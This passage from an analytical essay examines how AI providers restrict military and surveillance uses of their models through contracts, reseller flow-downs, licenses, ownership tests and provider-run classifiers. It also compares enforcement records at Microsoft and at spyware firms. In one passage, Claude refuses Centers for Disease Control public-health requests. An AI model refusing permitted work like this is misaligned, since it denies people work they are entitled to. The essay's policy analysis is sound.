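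OpenAI instead defined its limits mostly by reference to existing law and Pentagon policy. Under such a clause, Tillipman writes, the government is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". If the agency in case A, which profiles named people from purchased phone records, belonged to the Pentagon, its own lawyers would decide whether the project was lawful, and OpenAI could contest their answer only afterwards. A clause that repeats the law still has some value, because OpenAI could not normally sue over a stranger's Fourth Amendment rights but could claim that the military had breached its contract by violating them.

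OpenAI also says that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so that later changes cannot loosen its limits. Washington Technology explains that the published text only partly supports this, because it gives a date only for the directive on autonomous weapons. The White House has since ordered the Pentagon to update that directive. If the contract freezes the 2023 version, a looser update would not affect OpenAI's models. A stricter law would still bind the military, since the contract permits only lawful uses.

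A freeze could therefore only tighten the limits, but it would fix only the text of the law, and the government could still change how it interprets that text. For example, the secret court adopted its broad reading of "relevant" phone records without any change to the statute's wording.

Google reportedly accepted weaker terms, which state what the military "should not" do but give Google no veto over lawful operational decisions. Even if Google replaced "mass surveillance" with the functional definition from the earlier section, the Pentagon could listen to its objections and proceed anyway. The statement of intent may still give Google's employees or members of Congress a standard to hold the Pentagon to.

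| | Anthropic's proposal | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the limit | The provider's own ban | Existing law and Pentagon policy | A statement of what the system "should not" do |
| Use the Pentagon considers lawful | May still breach the contract | Probably allowed, unless the 2023 text or the clause on bought data forbids it | Allowed |
| What the provider can do | Claim a breach or stop supplying | Claim a breach, or block the use with its own filters | Object |

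### The argument for military control

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations, and Trump wrote that such decisions belong to the commander in chief. The argument behind this is strong. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but nobody elected Amodei. People who like Anthropic's two bans might not like the next company's. For example, a supplier with different politics could forbid the use of its model to defend Taiwan. A commander who relied on five suppliers would have to follow five sets of restrictions.

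The government also argued at the D.C. Circuit hearing in May that the military could not rely on a company that might cut off service over "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, thinks that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

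Anthropic's main reply is that it was setting the terms of a sale. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The Pentagon could reject the terms and buy from a competitor, which it promptly did. This reply gets weaker as the military comes to depend on one model. Tillipman recounts a March report in the Washington Post that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement. A supplier the military relies on that heavily has leverage over it, whatever the contract says about who makes military decisions.

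Another reply is that democratic control involves more than the executive. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the department that wants to use the system also decides what is lawful, often in secret, and Congress and the courts may not find out for years. Tillipman would have Congress and the courts settle these questions in public. But her criticism also applies to company bans, because a contract binds only the parties that signed it, and they can rewrite it privately. OpenAI's chief executive, for instance, announced the company's rewritten surveillance terms on social media.

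The democratic argument is most persuasive against a company that wants to review operations one by one. It is much weaker against a ban that the company states before the sale, because the government then knows what it is buying. Even Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. Hegseth's order to contractors punished Anthropic for doing so, and it is hard to see how military control over operations required the punishment.

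### What a provider can do about a breach

If the provider believes the government is breaking a clear ban, its options depend on the type of contract. Under ordinary procurement contracts, which the Federal Acquisition Regulation governs, the government can order changes and can end the contract for its own convenience. A contractor that disagrees must usually keep performing while it pursues a claim under the Contract Disputes Act, and if it wins, it normally gets money. That remedy suits a builder who has not been paid, but it does little for an AI company that objects to surveillance, because the company has no loss it could easily put a figure on and the surveillance continues during the dispute.

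The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts for many federal agencies. One of its long-standing clauses for commercial software forbids suppliers to revoke or suspend the government's rights on their own initiative, even when they believe an agency has broken the license. Anthropic's standard right to suspend customers would conflict with that clause, which is meant to prevail.

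The prototype agreements that the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, are "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the regulation and the Contract Disputes Act. The parties write their own rules on disputes, suspension and termination. A provider could therefore negotiate a right to stop one forbidden use while the rest of the work continues. A provider that forgets to ask for a remedy, or lacks the bargaining power to get one, could end up with none. OpenAI has not disclosed which type of contract covers its classified work.

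Termination is a clumsy remedy even where the contract allows it. It takes the model away from people who use it to translate documents or order spare parts, and it comes after the forbidden use has already happened.

A customer can also negotiate a contract that stops the vendor from cutting off service over a violation. In October 2025 The Guardian, with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported on leaked documents about Project Nimbus, Israel's 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon. According to the reports, the contract bars both companies from suspending or withdrawing service even if an Israeli agency violates their terms of service. Google has said that Israeli ministries on Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and its acceptable use policy. Both statements can be true, because the policy can apply to the ministries even if Google may not cut them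 off for breaking it.

An invented example shows what such terms do to a provider's decision. Suppose that a provider suspects a breach and is considering whether to terminate. If it is right, stopping the use is worth $50 million to it, counting its reputation and the harm it prevents. If a court later decides that there was no breach, the wrongful termination costs it $200 million. Let p be the chance that the provider would win. Terminating makes sense only if

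50p > 200(1 − p), which means p > 200 / 250, or 80 percent.

A provider that is 70 percent confident a customer is in breach expects to gain $35 million and lose $60 million by cutting the customer off, so it keeps supplying.

Better drafting raises p, but not always enough. If a vague clause gives the provider a 50 percent chance and a functional definition gives it 75 percent, the provider is still below the threshold for acting and does nothing. If the contract instead lets the provider suspend service on a reasonable belief, so that an honest mistake costs only $20 million in lost fees, the threshold falls to 20 / 70, about 29 percent, and the provider can justify acting even under the vague clause. Under a Nimbus-style ban, suspension is itself a breach, so the provider pays the $200 million even if it is right about the customer, and no level of confidence justifies acting.

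Retaliation also raises the confidence a provider needs before terminating, because the provider suffers it whether or not it is right. If terminating would lose the provider $50 million in government work on top of the other costs, it would break even only at 100 percent confidence. The losses could be much larger. In the D.C. Circuit case, Anthropic presented evidence that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. Some companies will act on principle anyway, as Anthropic did when it refused the clause, but this is harder once a contract is running, because walking away may then be a breach.

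Unlike British construction law, none of the three allocations gives the first decision to somebody independent. Since 1998, either side of most British building contracts has been able to take a dispute at any time to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. The parties must obey the decision until a court or arbitrator reaches a final one. An AI contract could copy this with a few adjudicators who hold security clearances. Four weeks is too slow to stop an airstrike but quick enough for a surveillance project that runs for months, like the one in case A. The Pentagon would probably object that an outsider's veto is no better than a vendor's, although the adjudicator, unlike the vendor, would not be selling a product.

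### Controls that the provider runs itself

A provider that cannot win a dispute in time may be able to prevent it with provider-side controls, which are technical measures it runs on its own systems, such as classifiers, logging and access limits. OpenAI relies heavily on these controls in the public defense of its agreement. It says that its models run only in the cloud, that it keeps "full discretion" over the safety systems around them, and that its own staff with security clearances will be involved.

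Controls such as classifiers apply the provider's reading of a rule first and leave the customer to object, whereas under a contract clause the customer acts and the provider objects later. A provider that can see its traffic could also group the requests in case A by account and notice that thousands of them concern the same few hundred phones. Anthropic had nothing comparable on the Pentagon's systems, where Claude Gov's monitoring could not block anything. A provider in that position can still influence what happens through training, since a model keeps its tendency to refuse certain requests wherever it is deployed.

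These controls may contradict the rest of the contract. If a classifier blocks a lawful use, the Pentagon will cite its right to use the system for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI can answer that the same sentence also mentions "well-established safety and oversight protocols". Nobody outside the parties knows which prevails. The Intercept obtained an amended contract dated February 27, but the government had blacked out the entire section called "System Oversight". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that the controls depend on the government's tolerance when he told employees he hoped that good models would keep it willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

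According to two other documents that The Intercept received, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to keep its models' refusals to a minimum. Both parties say that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract contains no such provision. A customer could still use such a provision to defeat a ban without changing the ban itself. Suppose a contract prohibits domestic surveillance and also requires minimal refusal rates. In a month of 10,000 requests, one model refuses 40, all of them attempts to profile Americans, and another refuses none. The second model meets the refusal requirement better, so the provider of the first would be under pressure to retrain it. A drafter who has to accept a refusal target should count only refusals that a reviewer finds mistaken.

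The D.C. Circuit's ruling also creates a risk for OpenAI. If a supply chain risk means an ability to "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, OpenAI fits that description better than Anthropic did, because it can update classifiers on a live military system. The Pentagon knowingly accepted this arrangement and has shown no sign of treating OpenAI as a supply chain risk. But the ruling would give the Pentagon a strong argument if the two fell out, and OpenAI would have to consider that before blocking anything important.

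A fair objection to provider-side controls is that they let the provider, instead of the customer, decide alone what a clause means. A classifier blocks requests without explanation, and the person whose request is blocked may have no one to appeal to. For example, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for public health work that few people would want to stop. A provider can reduce this problem by having its systems flag doubtful requests for quick human review and block only the clearest cases.

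The government has also proposed to limit such controls outside the military. In March 2026 GSA published a draft clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, that would extend the "any lawful" standard to civilian contracts. Under the draft, AI systems may not refuse to produce outputs or analyses because of the contractor's "discretionary policies". That would have helped the disease control agency, but also an immigration or tax agency that wanted to profile people from purchased data. Agencies that order through GSA's schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts, generally inherit the terms GSA has agreed, so one clause there could override usage policies across much of the civilian government. A provider could argue that a limit written into the contract is no longer "discretionary", but GSA would have to accept the limit first.

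## Restrictions that pass through partners and resellers

A provider can negotiate who interprets a clause only with the companies that sign its contract, and these often don't include the people who use its model. Anthropic began supplying the Pentagon in 2024 through Palantir, which builds data software for governments, and started working with the department directly only in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Albergotti (2026) reported in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* that Claude was available for classified work through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. An officer who used Claude on Palantir's platform was Palantir's customer, so Anthropic's restrictions applied to that officer only through other companies' contracts.

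### How a restriction weakens along the chain

In case B, a drone maker builds a model into software that ranks targets for an army. Suppose the provider's contract bans targeting. The drone maker's own contract with the army may leave out the ban or soften it, much as Anthropic once asked customers on Google's cloud to make only "reasonable efforts" to keep their users within the policy. Even if the drone maker copies the ban word for word, the army has made its promise only to the drone maker, so ordinarily only the drone maker can sue if the army breaks it.

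Some buyers never see the model maker's terms. According to Washington Technology, many agencies get AI as an add-on to office software they already license, and the terms of the existing agreement then apply. For instance, Microsoft's Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's models, but an agency that turns on Copilot has a contract with Microsoft.

Judge Rita Lin's August 2026 ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal.) shows how little control Anthropic had over its model once it reached the Pentagon through partners. The Pentagon's platform partners had agreed to Anthropic's separate military policy, which allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but kept the company's two bans. Lin called the policy a "purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. Anthropic delivered a finished model, which cloud companies and the department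 tested. After that, Anthropic could see neither prompts nor risk scores, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from Palantir, the Pentagon or the press.

Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude, running in Palantir's Maven Smart System, proposed targets for the American campaign in Iran. Anthropic's military policy probably allowed this, but if it had banned ranking targets, Anthropic would have depended on Palantir to enforce the ban.

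### A question after a raid

Soon after the January raid that captured Maduro, an Anthropic official discussed it with a Palantir executive at one of the companies' regular check-ins. According to Albergotti, the executive concluded that Anthropic disapproved of Claude's use in the operation and told the Pentagon so. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said on a podcast quoted by Fortune (2026) that he feared a guardrail or a refusal could put soldiers at risk in "the next fight like this one".

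Anthropic disputes this account. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the company had not discussed specific operations with any partner outside "routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Lin noted that the government's record did not show whether the official had doubted Claude's abilities, the operation's legality or something else. Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use.

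In his memo to justify blacklisting Anthropic, Michael described the use as "clearly permitted" under the company's terms with the Pentagon's prime contractor. If so, the Pentagon was relying on a contract it had not signed, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone was complying with it. A provider in that position has to ask its partner how the customer is using its AI, and the customer may take the question as a threat. A clause entitling the provider to regular reports on use would make such questions routine.

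The partner also has reasons to side with its customer. Albergotti reports that language models usually make up only 10 to 20 percent of a customized Palantir application. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells the platform, so it benefits if customers think models are interchangeable. But if Sankar is right, an integrator has little to fear from losing one model supplier.

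Suppose an integrator earns $60 million from an army and could switch to a rival's model for $5 million. If enforcing the provider's ban carries a 20 percent risk of losing the army's business, enforcement costs the integrator $12 million on average. Ignoring the ban costs at most $5 million, because the integrator can switch models if the provider finds out and cuts off its access.

### Flow-down clauses and third-party rights

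A flow-down clause requires a partner to impose the same restrictions on its own customers, and to make them do the same if they resell. This supplies the missing terms, but the partner may still profit by not enforcing them. In the example, the provider could add a fixed payment of $20 million for failing to enforce the ban. If the provider has an even chance of discovering the failure, ignoring the ban would cost the integrator half of $25 million, or $12.5 million, on average, which is slightly more than enforcing it. American courts will enforce a fixed payment if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, and they allow more room when the loss is hard to prove, which helps a provider that would struggle to put a figure on the harm from surveillance.

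The Pentagon has long used flow-down clauses itself, requiring contractors that handle sensitive information to follow cybersecurity rules and pass them on to subcontractors that handle it. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors were not applying the rules consistently. The Pentagon began phasing in mandatory assessments in November 2025, which suggests it no longer thought contractors' promises to comply were enough.

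The Pentagon also used a flow-down against Anthropic. According to Lin's ruling, a March 5 memo told the Pentagon's offices to remove the company's products within 180 days and to write the prohibition into all current and future contracts. Contractors quickly began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. They responded this way because they depend on the Pentagon's business far more than on any one model.

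Even the Pentagon did not want to trace how its contractors used Claude. Bot Mutiny quotes the D.C. Circuit as accepting that a total exclusion avoided a "granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each prime contractor. A provider that bans only some uses cannot avoid that inquiry, and it will also meet resistance from partners who want to share less with it. The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears* reports that Palantir, Nvidia and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton have demanded new guarantees or cut back their use of AI models because they fear that providers could learn from their intellectual property.

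A provider can also ask for a right to enforce the partner's contract with the end user. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets someone outside a contract enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it and identifies that person. American law gives a similar right to people the parties intended to benefit, but not to those who only happen to benefit. Apple requires license agreements between App Store developers and their users to name Apple as a beneficiary with the right to enforce them against users. An AI provider could require the same of its resellers.

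A government would notice such a term, though ordinary customers would probably accept it without noticing. Under ordinary federal procurement contracts, a subcontractor usually cannot bring its own claim against the government and must persuade the prime contractor to bring one for it. Similarly, a model maker that supplies Palantir would be asking Palantir to sue its largest kind of customer over a restriction Palantir may not support, since Albergotti describes the company as opposed in principle to controlling how the government uses its technology.

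### Conditions on a license

Copyright can fill these gaps because it binds people who have signed nothing. Anyone who copies a protected work needs permission, so a person who copies outside the terms of a license infringes the copyright, even if they got the work from a stranger. The owner can then seek an injunction, which is harder to get for a broken promise. Whether the owner can enforce a restriction this way depends partly on whether it is a condition of the license or only a promise by the person who accepts it.

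Robert Jacobsen ran an open-source project that made software for controlling model trains. Matthew Katzer's company copied files from it into a commercial product without the authors' names and other notices that the license required. A trial judge thought this was at most a breach of contract. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit appeals court disagreed because the license allowed copying "provided that" the user kept the notices. Those words usually create a condition under California law, so copying without the notices could infringe the copyright.

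*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) shows that writing "provided that" before every restriction would not make every breach copyright infringement. Blizzard, which makes the online game World of Warcraft, banned bots, and MDY sold one that played the game's early levels automatically. Blizzard argued that players who used the bot broke their license and so infringed copyright each time their computers copied the game into memory. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected this argument. A breach infringes copyright only if it involves a right that copyright protects, such as copying or distributing the work. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement by calling it a condition.

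A ban on surveillance looks much more like the ban on bots than like the rule on notices. An agency that loads a model into memory to profile people makes the same copy as one that loads it to translate documents, and the provider objects only to the profiling. The provider therefore probably could not change the legal result by calling the ban a condition.

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that model weights and outputs are largely not copyrightable, which makes it unclear whether there is anything to license. Copyright protects what people create, and a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, come out of an automated training process. They also found that model creators had suspended some accounts, but none had sought money or an injunction to enforce its terms. They think bans on harmful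 uses have a better chance in court than bans on building competing models.

Henderson and Lemley's doubts matter much more when someone else holds the weights, because a provider that runs its own model can refuse service without owning a copyright. Lawmakers could fill the gap by giving a public authority power over the end user. California's AI Transparency Act, which Henderson and Lemley cite, already does so for one narrow purpose. It requires large developers to bind licensees to keep the model's ability to label its output, and to revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed it. The state can sue a licensee that keeps using the model after its license is revoked.

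### Models that anyone can download

Meta's Llama license incorporates a policy that bans military uses, and anyone who passes the model on must include a copy of the license. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at institutions linked to the Chinese military had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. Meta said the use was unauthorized and broke its policy, but the researchers already had the weights, so Meta could not switch the model off.

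Three days later, Meta made an exception for American defense agencies and their contractors. Companies such as Lockheed Martin care about license terms, so the written ban had probably kept some of them away. The ban had therefore restrained customers Meta turned out to be willing to serve, but not the foreign military it wanted to exclude.

License terms also disappear without anyone meaning harm. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licenses across 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and into 140,000 software projects on GitHub, where programmers share code. They found that 35.5 percent of transitions from model to application dropped restrictive clauses by relicensing under permissive terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that when developers adapt each other's models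 on Hugging Face, licenses tend to drift from restrictive ones, including those of Llama and Google's Gemma, toward permissive ones.

Neither study measures how many people then used a model for something its maker had banned, and much of the loss is probably due to carelessness. Jewitt and colleagues' prototype, which checks almost 200 license clauses, could resolve 86.4 percent of the conflicts in applications. In principle, a developer who relabels a Llama model as unrestricted cannot give away rights that belong to Meta. But if Henderson and Lemley are right about copyright, a person who downloads the relabeled copy has not infringed any copyright or promised Meta anything, and Meta may have a claim only against the developer who changed the label.

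### Rules about who owns the customer

A banned customer can also get access through a company it owns. Anthropic does not sell to companies in China, but some had gained access through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to organizations whose ownership puts them under the control of a country it does not serve, wherever they operate. Its main example was a company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in such a country.

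American export controls had the same gap, because a sanctioned company's subsidiaries were not automatically subject to its restrictions. The Commerce Department's 50% affiliates rule, also issued in September 2025, extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by restricted companies. The rule adds their stakes together, so it covers a chip buyer if one restricted company holds 30 percent and another holds 25 percent. The government suspended the rule that November for a year during a trade truce with China. The rule had been in force for only about six weeks, too short a time to show whether it works. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027.

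In McBarnet's orphan subsidiary, the parent owned exactly half the shares but controlled every decision. The government's rule would cover it, because 50 percent is enough. Anthropic's numerical example would not, but its general wording about control would. If the parent cut its stake to 49 percent and kept its voting power, only Anthropic's wording would still apply. A test of control is harder to design around but also harder to check, because company registers may show who owns the shares, while a private voting agreement can remain undisclosed.

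In November 2026 the government adopted another ownership test for companies that rent computing power abroad instead of buying chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop firms from getting around export limits through data centers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on November 19. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power "to or for" companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

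Companies can move their headquarters, and may have good commercial reasons to do so. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved its head office to Singapore in 2025. A test based only on headquarters would treat Manus as Singaporean from then on, regardless of who ran it.

Ownership tests work best for excluding a particular group of customers, but weapons and surveillance restrictions mostly concern what a customer does. If an agency that has accepted a surveillance ban buys finished reports from an independent data company, no ownership threshold would cover the arrangement, because neither owns any part of the other. The words "to or for" fit this case better because they include work that one company does on another's behalf. A provider that used them in its surveillance ban could hold the data company responsible for producing the reports, if it had a contract with that company and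 could learn who the reports were for.

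## What enforcement records show

A ban on work done "to or for" an agency helps a provider only if somebody finds out about the work. Suppliers of cloud storage, spyware and AI models have all had customers who appeared to break a restriction on surveillance or weapons. The records are patchy but allow a rough comparison of what each clause covered, how the customer described its use, who discovered the problem, what the supplier could see, how the supplier responded, and whether the work moved elsewhere.

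### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025, +972 Magazine, The Guardian and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit and rough equivalent of the NSA, had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Before that, the unit could keep the calls of only tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. Three intelligence sources said officers had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

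The unit seems not to have needed a false label, because "storage" was a true description of the work and general enough not to suggest a breach. Microsoft says it worked with the unit on cybersecurity, and that the unit wanted to test how well Azure protected data. Leaked documents show that the unit told Microsoft it intended to move up to 70 percent of its data to Azure, including top secret material. The summaries of a 2021 meeting between the unit's commander and Microsoft's chief executive did not mention Palestinians. One intelligence source said that Microsoft's Israeli managers were not supposed to know what the data was, but knew that it consisted of audio files and that the army had run out of space.

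In early 2025 the general policy in Microsoft's *For Online Services* banned using its services "to violate the rights of others" but did not mention surveillance. Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services was more specific, and banned "ongoing surveillance" or "persistent tracking" of a person without valid consent. The code would cover a model that transcribed or translated the calls, but not a server that only stored them. Microsoft said publicly that its terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, but that phrase appeared in neither the policy nor the code, and Microsoft never said which clause the unit had broken.

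Microsoft looked into the matter twice. In May 2025, after interviewing dozens of employees, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence of a breach, but added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds. It later hired the law firm Covington & Burling because The Guardian had made "additional and precise allegations". Neither Microsoft nor the firm opened the customer's files. They worked from financial statements, emails and other business records. Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that these records supported elements of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

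The contrast between the two reviews suggests that business records are useful mainly to someone who already knows what to look for. Microsoft also depended on what its staff chose to tell it. According to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, a 2026 comparison by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, the first review cleared the company partly because "those who knew most told the least".

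The volume of data alone could have been a warning. The Guardian equated 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data with about 200 million hours of audio. Sources put the call archive at up to 8,000 terabytes, or about 140 million hours at the same rate. If the unit had recorded only 40,000 suspects, that would be 3,500 hours each, or nearly five months of continuous talking. A storage bill doesn't show what anyone said, but one that large for an intelligence unit's audio files is hard to reconcile with monitoring a list of suspects.

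On September 25, 2025, 50 days after the story appeared, Microsoft announced that it had disabled specified subscriptions. This narrow response was consistent with its terms, which allow it to suspend service only as far as reasonably necessary. But the Israeli military had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the work from moving to one of them, according to the Associated Press report *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products* in SecurityWeek.

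The work had apparently already moved. *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian report reprinted in the Irish Examiner, cites sources who said that the data left the Netherlands within days of publication and that Unit 8200 planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Amazon, which did not comment, is also one of the two suppliers in Project Nimbus, whose contract reportedly forbids them to cut Israel off. Israeli officials said they had backed up the data and lost no operational capability, according to *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025). Officials have a reason to play down the damage, but the dates fit their account.

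Microsoft kept investigating. In May 2026 the head of its Israeli sales office left after an inquiry into whether the office had been open with headquarters about the defense ministry's use of Azure. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that several governance managers also left, and that Microsoft France temporarily took over the office. By then, defense units had moved much of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google. The ministry still wanted to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of the year, but on a smaller scale.

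In June, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirmed the earlier findings and announced five changes, including stricter review before the company signs national security contracts, closer attention to how staff in some countries handle security clearances, and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. These changes could have helped, since some employees probably knew what the files were, but none of them lets Microsoft see more of what a customer stores. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) notes that nobody working for Microsoft ever examined the data and that the summary omits the departures in Israel.

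A shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026), a faith-based justice group in Seattle, criticizes Microsoft because The Guardian, not the company's own human rights checks, found the misuse. The criticism is fair, but the obvious remedy, inspecting customers' files, conflicts with the privacy Microsoft promises every customer. Microsoft refused to open the files for that reason, and a hospital or a newspaper would want it to keep that promise. Berger warns that if suppliers often cut off security agencies, the agencies may stop relying on private companies. Suppliers would then probably have even less chance to notice abuse.

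### Spyware companies

Companies that sell hacking tools to governments restricted surveillance uses before AI companies did. Paragon, an Israeli firm, sells Graphite, spyware that secretly reads the messages on a phone. Paragon's terms barred customers from targeting journalists and members of civil society. On January 31, 2025, WhatsApp announced that someone had used Paragon's spyware against about 90 of its users. The Italians among them included Francesco Cancellato, who edits the news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini, a founder of a charity that rescues migrants at sea.

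Paragon suspended Italy's access and, according to The Guardian, ended the contract a few days later for breach of its terms. In June the Italian parliament's intelligence committee said instead that the two sides had agreed to end the contract. The committee found that the intelligence services had lawfully used Graphite on Casarini and a colleague, and reported that they did so because of the two men's suspected links to illegal immigration, not their human rights work. It found no evidence that the services had targeted Cancellato.

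A clause that protects named groups is open to the kind of relabeling in Italy's explanation, where the customer describes a protected person as a different kind of person. A drafter could address this by protecting anyone who does humanitarian work, whatever else the customer suspects them of. But a smuggler could then get protection by joining a charity, so the clause would also need a way to handle genuine criminal suspects.

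Paragon could not check for itself whether anyone had used Graphite against Cancellato, because the customer controlled the servers that held the usage logs. It said it had offered the Italian authorities a way to find out, and that it ended the contracts because they declined. Italian officials regarded such a check as too invasive for an intelligence service. If Paragon's account is right, the refusal gave it a ground for leaving without having to prove the breach. Days after Paragon's statement, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported traces of Graphite on the phone of another Fanpage journalist. Nobody has publicly shown whether Italy replaced Graphite with another company's tool.

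NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, used a different kind of restriction, licensing Pegasus only for investigating and preventing terrorism and serious crime. This prohibits every unlisted use, but a customer can still argue that its target is a terrorist or a criminal. In 2022, for example, Citizen Lab reported that at least 63 people linked to the Catalan independence movement had been targeted with Pegasus. Spain's intelligence chief reportedly told a parliamentary committee that judges had approved the surveillance of 18 people.

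In December 2021, Israel's defense ministry tried to tighten the definition of "serious crime" by requiring governments that buy Israeli spyware to sign a declaration limiting it to crimes punishable by at least six years in prison. The declaration also said that expressing an opinion or criticizing the state did not count as a serious crime. The six-year threshold still depends on each buyer's own criminal code, so a government that wants to monitor its critics can lengthen the sentence for "spreading false news". The exclusion for criticism is harder to get around because it applies regardless of the sentence.

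In 2021 NSO reported that it had disconnected five customers over abuse since 2016, at a cost of more than $100 million in revenue. Court filings made public in 2024 put the number at ten. In August 2020 NSO told its adviser Cherie Blair that a customer might have hacked Princess Haya, the former wife of Dubai's ruler, and her lawyers during a custody case in London. Blair warned the lawyers, and NSO later ended the contract. A Citizen Lab researcher had independently noticed the hacking at about the same time. According to The New York Times, NSO also cut off Saudi Arabia after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018 but resumed work there the next year.

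The largest penalty for misuse of NSO's Pegasus spyware came from a lawsuit by WhatsApp, not from NSO's own restrictions. WhatsApp sued in 2019 after finding that NSO's system had used its servers to attack about 1,400 phones. In December 2024 a federal judge in California held NSO liable for hacking and for breaking WhatsApp's terms of service. A jury then awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation, mostly for staff time spent on the attack, and $167 million in punitive damages. In October 2025 the judge cut the punitive award to about $4 million and barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. AI companies that worry about proving a loss from a surveillance breach could count what their response cost, as WhatsApp did. But the punitive damages depended on the hacking claims, and a customer that profiles people with a model it has paid for has not hacked anyone.

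NSO had long said that its customers operate Pegasus, but WhatsApp's lawyers cited evidence that a customer only entered a phone number and NSO's system did the rest. A supplier's claim that it cannot see what customers do therefore deserves some skepticism, particularly when the supplier runs the system.

Cellebrite, another Israeli company, sells devices that unlock phones and copy their contents. In December 2024 Amnesty International reported that Serbian police had used one to unlock a journalist's phone and then installed spyware on it. Two months later Cellebrite said it had stopped some Serbian customers from using its products, but did not name them. When Citizen Lab reported in early 2026 that Kenyan and Jordanian authorities had used Cellebrite on activists' phones, the company did not announce a similar suspension. Outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence was weaker or Cellebrite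 had become less willing to act.

### Anthropic's refusals to law enforcement contractors

In September 2025 Albergotti reported for Semafor that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies. The agencies that wanted to use Claude included the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The contractors asked for permission first, so Anthropic did not have to detect anything. It declined because its policy banned domestic surveillance.

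Two White House officials complained to Semafor that Anthropic applied its policy selectively, for political reasons, and that the policy's vague wording allowed a broad interpretation. The policy did not define domestic surveillance in a law enforcement context. OpenAI's policy banned "unauthorized monitoring", which implied that monitoring with legal authority was acceptable. The complaint about vagueness has some merit, because a contractor could not have told from Anthropic's text whether, for example, searching a suspect's seized messages was allowed. Anthropic had rewritten its law enforcement section shortly before the story appeared, and said it still supported appropriate back-office and analytical work.

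The public does not know what the contractors wanted to do, so it cannot judge whether the refusals were right. The refusals do show that broad wording can work when the provider decides before the use begins and the customer is honest about its plans. The wording also gave the government a grievance months before the Pentagon demanded an "all lawful uses" clause. Some contractors had few alternatives, because Claude was in some cases the only leading model cleared for top secret work through Amazon's cloud. Nobody reported whether the agencies got the same help from another company.

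### What the AI labs publish

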